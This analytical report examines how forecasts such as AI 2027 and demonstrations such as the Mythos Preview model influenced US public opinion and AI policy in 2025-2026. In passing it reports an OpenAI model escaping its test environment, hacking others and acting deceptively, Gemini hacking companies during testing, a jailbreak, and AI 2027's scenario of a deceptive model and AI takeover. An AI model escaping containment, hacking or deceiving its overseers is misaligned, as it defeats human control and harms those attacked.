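The research firm Engagious tested whether concrete examples could make warnings about catastrophic AI risks more believable. In July and August 2026, it played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. The messages began with familiar concerns such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then turned to catastrophic risks and ended with proposed regulations. Engagious' report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), does not identify a client.

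In July the script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August the script described an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, hacked others (including the AI company Hugging Face) and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of it. Engagious reports that the script had a sizable persuasive effect and that participants no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering.

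This is what one would expect if conservatives had discounted the July warnings because of who gave them. An incident can't be an attempt to promote a company, though someone's account of it can. But the test had no control group, and Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. The August version acknowledged that AI risks sound like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the more popular claim that it is dehumanizing. The incident could therefore have been less persuasive than it seemed.

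Participants in July supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives liked specific measures, such as a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, more than the idea of "more regulation." So an official who wants outside testing of AI models may not need to convince voters of an AI timeline first. But the script included a claim that AI companies weren't taking safety seriously, which encourages participants to approve of whatever measures follow. Participants also did not have to consider what the measures would cost.

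### Polls and what has changed since 2024

Polls on AI are sensitive to wording, as GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns, partly because people mean different things by "AI" and the technology keeps changing. The sponsor also matters. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, paid for a poll asking Americans how concerned they were about AI's long-term effects on society. A majority were concerned, although only half had thought about those effects with any frequency. Such a question invites people to express concern without weighing it against benefits, and some may have formed their opinion as they answered.

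Another question in the same poll is more useful for studying timelines. It asked when AI would be able to do various things, with answers ranging from "already can" to "never." AI could already do some of these things, so anyone who chose a later answer for them had underestimated it. Questions about worry can't reveal this kind of mistake, because a person can be very worried about AI without knowing what it can do. The Future of Life Institute found that many people recognized what AI could do but knew less about its harmful abilities.

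The Pew Research Center, which does not campaign on AI, asks whether people are more excited or more concerned about AI in daily life, so respondents at least have to weigh one against the other. TechRadar reports that the share of Americans under 30 who were more concerned rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 55 percent in 2026, while the share more excited fell from 25 to 11 percent. Some of this change probably came before Menon and Zhang's experiment, because ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The figures also don't measure whether people now expect AI to advance faster or just like it less.

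Most of the experiments took place in 2024 or earlier, so their participants had not seen what AI did in 2026. A forecast that AI will replace many workers by 2030 may now seem more believable than it did in March 2024, or less believable to people who remember hearing the same forecast for 2026. Officials may also react differently from the public, just as policymakers and students reacted differently to the climate charts in Paris. Officials have staff to check a forecast and, unlike the survey participants, have to choose between a retraining program and other uses of the same money.

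## Forecasts, demonstrations and US policy on AI in 2025 and 2026

In spring 2025, US Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems outgrow human control within a few years. The federal government kept its hands-off policy on AI afterward. In spring 2026, Vance learned that an AI model called Claude Mythos Preview could already find serious flaws in the software that banks and hospitals depend on. This was a demonstration, meaning evidence of what a model can do now, and the government began to change its policy within weeks. The comparison between the two events is rough, because a year had passed and having read the scenario may have made the demonstration easier to believe.

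### The AI 2027 scenario

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote it with three colleagues. *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company month by month. The company's AI agents are clumsy assistants in mid-2025, become superhuman programmers by March 2027, and then speed up the research that improves them. China steals one of the models and stays a few months behind. Late in 2027 the company's staff find signs that their newest model is deceiving them, and a committee of executives and government officials has to choose between slowing down and keeping the lead.

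The story then has two endings. In one, the committee races on, and AI systems with goals of their own take control and kill nearly everyone. In the other, researchers slow down and fix the problem. A guest on Lawfare's podcast explained that this ending is also troubling, because the few people on the committee then control the AI systems.

Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that much of this was "guesswork," though they had based it on trends and interviews with experts. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if any one of them is improbable. Adding detail can make a story much less likely to come true. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has an 11 percent chance.

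### How the dates moved

The year in the title of "AI 2027" was Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. By publication his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, but the team still considered 2027 the most likely single year, and setting the story later would have meant rewriting a nearly finished draft.

That choice caused trouble around the end of 2025, when they published a new model with later median dates. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained of substantial errors in the press coverage. According to the post, newspapers including the Guardian and the Washington Post had compared the old most likely year with the new median, which made the delay look longer than it was. The team admitted that it hadn't displayed its old medians very prominently.

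Critics also used the later dates. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction and argued that the United States had built its national policy around it. He added that Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, was angry about having been misled. If Marcus is right about Krishnan, forecasters lost some trust inside the White House over a revision they would regard as routine.

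A few months later the forecasts moved back to earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They now thought METR's time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought AI would need to reach this point from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. A summer update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the dates slightly earlier again.

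The April update also estimated that real events had moved about 65 percent as fast as the story. At that pace, the story's 23 months between publication and superhuman programmers would become 35, ending in early 2028. That would be a delay of only 12 months, but putting a year in the title encourages people to judge the whole document by that date, much as the "12 years" headline did for the IPCC.

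In July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants to slow research, make AI companies more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. The 2040 date is a target, not a forecast, but people who remember the first title could easily mistake it for another postponement of the group's forecast.

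### The race with China

Racing ruins everyone in one of the scenario's endings, so Kokotajlo and Lifland can hardly have meant to recommend it. But a reader who believes that China is a few months behind and won't stop may conclude that the United States has to hurry. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* argues that most people did take the scenario as a warning about competition with China. As evidence, it cites an interview in which Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

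That answer shows how Vance reasoned about a pause, but it doesn't show that the scenario made him want more speed, because the administration already wanted it. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that President Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI safety testing on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In February, two months before *AI 2027* appeared, Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety." These dates also weaken Marcus's claim that the scenario shaped national policy.

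White House officials also meant something different by the AI race. In September 2025, Krishnan said the race was about getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). A country in that race loses sales if it pauses, however far away superintelligence is. An official could therefore agree with *AI 2027* that there was a race and ignore its forecast of the outcome.

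Federal policy over the next year showed no sign that the scenario had encouraged caution. White House advisers pushed Congress to block state laws on AI, with Vance as a go-between, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order against state rules. In April 2026, Platformer's sources said officials were still pressing Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon AI safety bills.

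### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026. The company said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Some of these vulnerabilities had gone unnoticed for decades, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026). Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave about 50 companies access so that they could repair their software before anyone else had a similar tool.

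Senior officials heard about Anthropic's Mythos model before its release. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) cites a source who said Anthropic had briefed the government beforehand. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) relays a report that Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of leading technology companies a week before the release.

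*How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes what seems to be the same call. Vance, alarmed in part by a White House briefing, told the chief executives that the new models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and that local governments weren't equipped to cope. On April 7, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest banks to a meeting about the same danger, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026).

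Most of these officials therefore received a description, like *AI 2027*, but experts could check this one within days. CryptoSlate's *Fed, Treasury warn banks* pointed out that the case for alarm rested on Anthropic's own documents. That is a fair complaint about what the public could see, but companies with access to the model could test each flaw themselves. By early May, the National Security Agency (NSA) was using the model to look for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's products.

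The government also had ample reason to dismiss Anthropic's claims. The Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, and the two sides were in court. On March 2 Bessent had announced that the Treasury would stop using Anthropic's products, but five weeks later he was warning banks about what its newest model could do. Officials can apparently set aside their distrust of a source when they can check the claim and would have to deal with a failure themselves.

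The information did not reach everyone who needed it. In late April, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect banks and power plants, still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

### From the briefing to the June order

The White House took eight weeks to turn its alarm into an executive order. On April 17, Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) describes the meeting as a potential thaw. In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models.

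Officials disagreed about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, the president's top economic adviser, compared future AI reviews to the approval of new drugs. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reports that Wiles and David Sacks were among those who quickly played the remark down. Sacks, a venture capitalist who had recently left his post as the White House's AI czar, said on his podcast that he didn't think Mythos was the "existential threat" people were treating it as, provided they used AI to strengthen their defenses. Bessent, by contrast, privately expressed alarm that policy was moving too slowly, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026).

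Trump abruptly postponed the order in late May, after the White House had invited AI executives to the signing (Lennett 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, attribute the delay to a few last-minute calls. The order he signed on June 2 was nearly identical. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, notes two main differences. The government would get access to a model for up to 30 days before other partners did, down from 90, and the Commerce Secretary gained a say. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days. A critic quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier* considered the cut from 90 days to 30 a very small concession, given how strongly Trump had objected to the earlier draft.

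Under Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models," using classified tests of what they can do in cyberattacks. Developers may then offer the government early access. The order specifies that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory license.

The order doesn't mention Mythos or Anthropic, but it asks agencies to help "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities," which is close to the list that Vance gave the chief executives in April. The House Republican Policy Committee's summary, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also justifies the order by citing the danger from models that find unknown vulnerabilities and write programs to exploit them. Together with the Journal's account of the briefing and the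 call, this is good evidence that Mythos led to the order.

### The Commerce Department's letter of June 12

Ten days later, on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed a mandatory restriction on Anthropic, which had just released a new model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. His letter required the company to get a license before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said it could comply only by shutting the models off for all its customers.

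The immediate trigger is fairly clear. *Emergency Pod: Claude Fable* (Schneider, 2026) mentions a jailbreak (a way to get around a model's safeguards) and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) confirms that Amazon took its concerns to Bessent. As an investor, Amazon benefits from Anthropic's success, but it also competes with Anthropic by building its own models.

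The motive is harder to establish. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports an official's explanation that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. It also raises the possibility that the administration wanted to crush a company it disliked. The decision process doesn't settle the question. The head of the export control bureau told Congress that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

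The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says the withdrawal followed a national security review carried out with Anthropic. On June 26, while the controls were still in force, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had asked it to. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government now decides when companies may release their best models, despite the promise in the June 2 order. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects mainly to the secrecy. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that the rules of the "voluntary framework" were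 still unpublished in October.

### Causes and coincidences

On September 29, leading AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

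The accord came after Mythos, after a summer of reports about misbehaving AI agents, and two weeks after Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. It also came five weeks before the midterm elections. Any of these could have contributed, but the timing alone isn't enough to tell which did. There is better evidence about what influenced several of the earlier decisions.

| Decision in 2026 | Evidence about its cause | Strength |
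|---|---|---|
| Meeting with bank chiefs, April 7 | People familiar with it say officials wanted banks to prepare for Mythos and similar models | Strong |
| Executive order, June 2 | Briefing and call about new models came first; its wording matches Vance's concerns | Strong |
| Early access cut from 90 to 30 days | Industry officials had pushed for a shorter period | Fairly strong |
| Export controls, June 12 | Jailbreak report from Amazon; long feud with Anthropic | Trigger clear, motive disputed |
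| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June 26 | OpenAI said the government asked for it | Strong |
| Accord, September 29 | Several possible causes came first | Sequence only |

### Amodei's explanation

In June, Amodei offered an explanation for the change. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that people who followed the growth of AI could see where it was heading, but anyone looking only at current models saw something like the latest consumer app. This made it hard to convince most policymakers to do much. In his view, Mythos made AI's power and risks "undeniable," and officials became more open to acting.

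The June order supports Amodei, but he underrates what forecasts had already achieved. Biden's 2023 order told companies to test their models and share the results with the government. California and New York passed AI transparency laws in 2025, with Anthropic's support, and Amodei himself presents them as preparation for risks that had not yet arrived. These measures placed little burden on companies, and Trump could cancel Biden's order with a signature. One would expect officials facing the Collingridge dilemma to act this way.

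One of those early steps, Biden's creation of the AI Safety Institute, also made the response to Mythos easier. The institute might not have existed without the earlier forecasts. When Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to early access in May, the government assigned the review of their models to the institute, which Trump's officials had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 while mocking the idea behind it.

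Other causes could account for part of what Amodei credits to Mythos.

Incidents with AI agents probably did not prompt the June order, because most became public too late. In August the Center for American Progress still called them "recently disclosed." LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* cites Google's admission that its Gemini model hacked three companies in May during testing, and uses such cases to argue for slowing down. The incidents may have mattered more in September. If so, that would support Amodei's broader point that events persuade officials better than forecasts, but it would also suggest that Mythos had less influence.

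Electoral pressure is a weak explanation for the content of the order about software vulnerabilities. The midterm elections took place in November, so their result can't have caused anything in June or September, although officials may have been worrying about it. Platformer describes a public backlash against data centers that was putting the administration at odds with its own voters, but the order does nothing for people who object to data centers.

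Industry interests explain the details of the response better than its origin. Companies appear to have delayed the June order and shortened its review period. But on June 12 a company's complaint led to a much harsher measure than anything in the order.

Security agencies may have mattered a great deal, but outsiders can't tell. If the NSA confirmed Anthropic's claims in private, officials may have trusted their own experts rather than the company. That would be consistent with Amodei's account, since agencies can verify a demonstration but not a forecast for 2027.

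Sacks, the strongest advocate of a hands-off policy, had also recently left his White House post, and Bessent and Wiles became more involved. The threat to banks gave Bessent an obvious reason to act, because keeping the financial system safe is part of a treasury secretary's job. *AI 2027*, by contrast, described a danger to everyone and didn't give any particular department a specific task.

### Messengers with something to gain

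Most of the people who warned the government about AI also worked for, led or took money from the companies that build it. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Two reasons to take them seriously are that many presumably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable, and that they know more than outsiders about what is coming. But employees of a leading company could gain if a slowdown kept competitors from catching up.

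Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, drew the same suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, criticized Trump for rejecting regulation but also didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Better evidence about AI's growth wouldn't win over critics like these, because they already accept much of the forecast and what they distrust is the forecaster's remedy.

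Sacks makes the harsher charge of "regulatory capture," meaning that companies use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. He had spoken of a strategy "based on fearmongering" well before Mythos. According to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), he responded to the September essay by saying that companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down.

The usual reply is that a company that slows down alone loses customers to its competitors, and in his essay Amodei blames commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom." Sacks is still partly right. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of a waiting period that Amodei wants to put into law. A company can evidently wait two weeks on its own, though it may not be able to wait three months.

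That longer wait was the most novel of Amodei's November proposals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block dangerous training. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, AI's time horizon would not quite double in 90 days.

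Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that the plan got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The heads of other AI companies had been more receptive to the September call, which Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all supported. If rules served only Anthropic, its main rivals would have little reason to want them. But rules can also protect all four large developers from smaller competitors, so their shared support doesn't reassure a startup.

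Legislators can examine that possibility without knowing anyone's motives by asking who would have to comply. Sacks did this in October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his objection to a draft bill that would cover every model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. He argued that this threshold would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley." His argument relies on exponential growth, since the same amount of computing gets cheaper every year. Congress could address his objection by raising the threshold on a schedule, and the bill's supporters could show good faith by agreeing.

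Officials should also be careful when counting how many people agree with a warning. The Journal quotes Brad Carson, who runs a nonprofit that favors stronger safeguards, praising the government's change of course. It adds that Anthropic has given money to a political group he co-leads. Platformer's columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Adam Conner wrote both the Center for American Progress report and the later Lawfare article on licensing. None of this makes their arguments wrong, but an official who treated them as independent confirmations would be too confident. Sacks, who invests in technology companies, has interests too.

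### The cost of waiting for proof

Amodei worries that the steps governments began to take in 2026 are "at least a year out of step" with AI. The gap can grow much wider in a legislature. If Congress designed a law around a demonstration in the first month of its two-year term and passed it in the last, the law would apply to models with time horizons 11 times as long as the demonstrated model's at METR's older doubling time, or 100 times as long at the recent one.

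The executive branch acted much faster. The June order came eight weeks after the Mythos announcement, and officials reportedly finished the framework in early August, about four months after the announcement. Even so, at the faster pace, the time horizon would have doubled once by then.

In this case, waiting for proof may have done little harm. The first company with the capability withheld the model, warned the government, and gave software makers time to repair their products. Officials can't count on the next developer doing the same. Within about a month, OpenAI was previewing a model with similar abilities to a limited group. If a criminal group or a hostile government had developed the capability first, officials would have learned about it from an attack.

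Waiting also leaves little time to design a good response. The administration had no agreed test for when a model was too dangerous to release, so on June 12 it relied on a company's complaint and a law written for exports. Customers around the world lost access overnight. Chris McGuire, a guest on Schneider's podcast, complained that the measure cut off Canadians while loopholes still let the chips that run such models reach China. If officials had settled on a procedure in 2025, they could have used a more precise measure.

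Acting early can also go wrong. Amodei concedes that laws written in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers, because nobody knew what form those dangers would take. Anyone who had rewritten cybersecurity law for an AI takeover in 2027 might have spent money on the wrong thing. A third option is to start with measures that make the public safer without placing significant burdens on innovation. LawAI calls these measures "radical optionality" and wants governments to adopt them aggressively before knowing how AI will develop.

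A demonstration persuades people mainly about what it demonstrates. Mythos showed that AI could find and exploit software flaws, and testing under the June order covers only cyber capabilities. Amodei expects biological risks to follow soon and thinks that AI systems acting on their own may not be far behind, but for officials both warnings are still forecasts.
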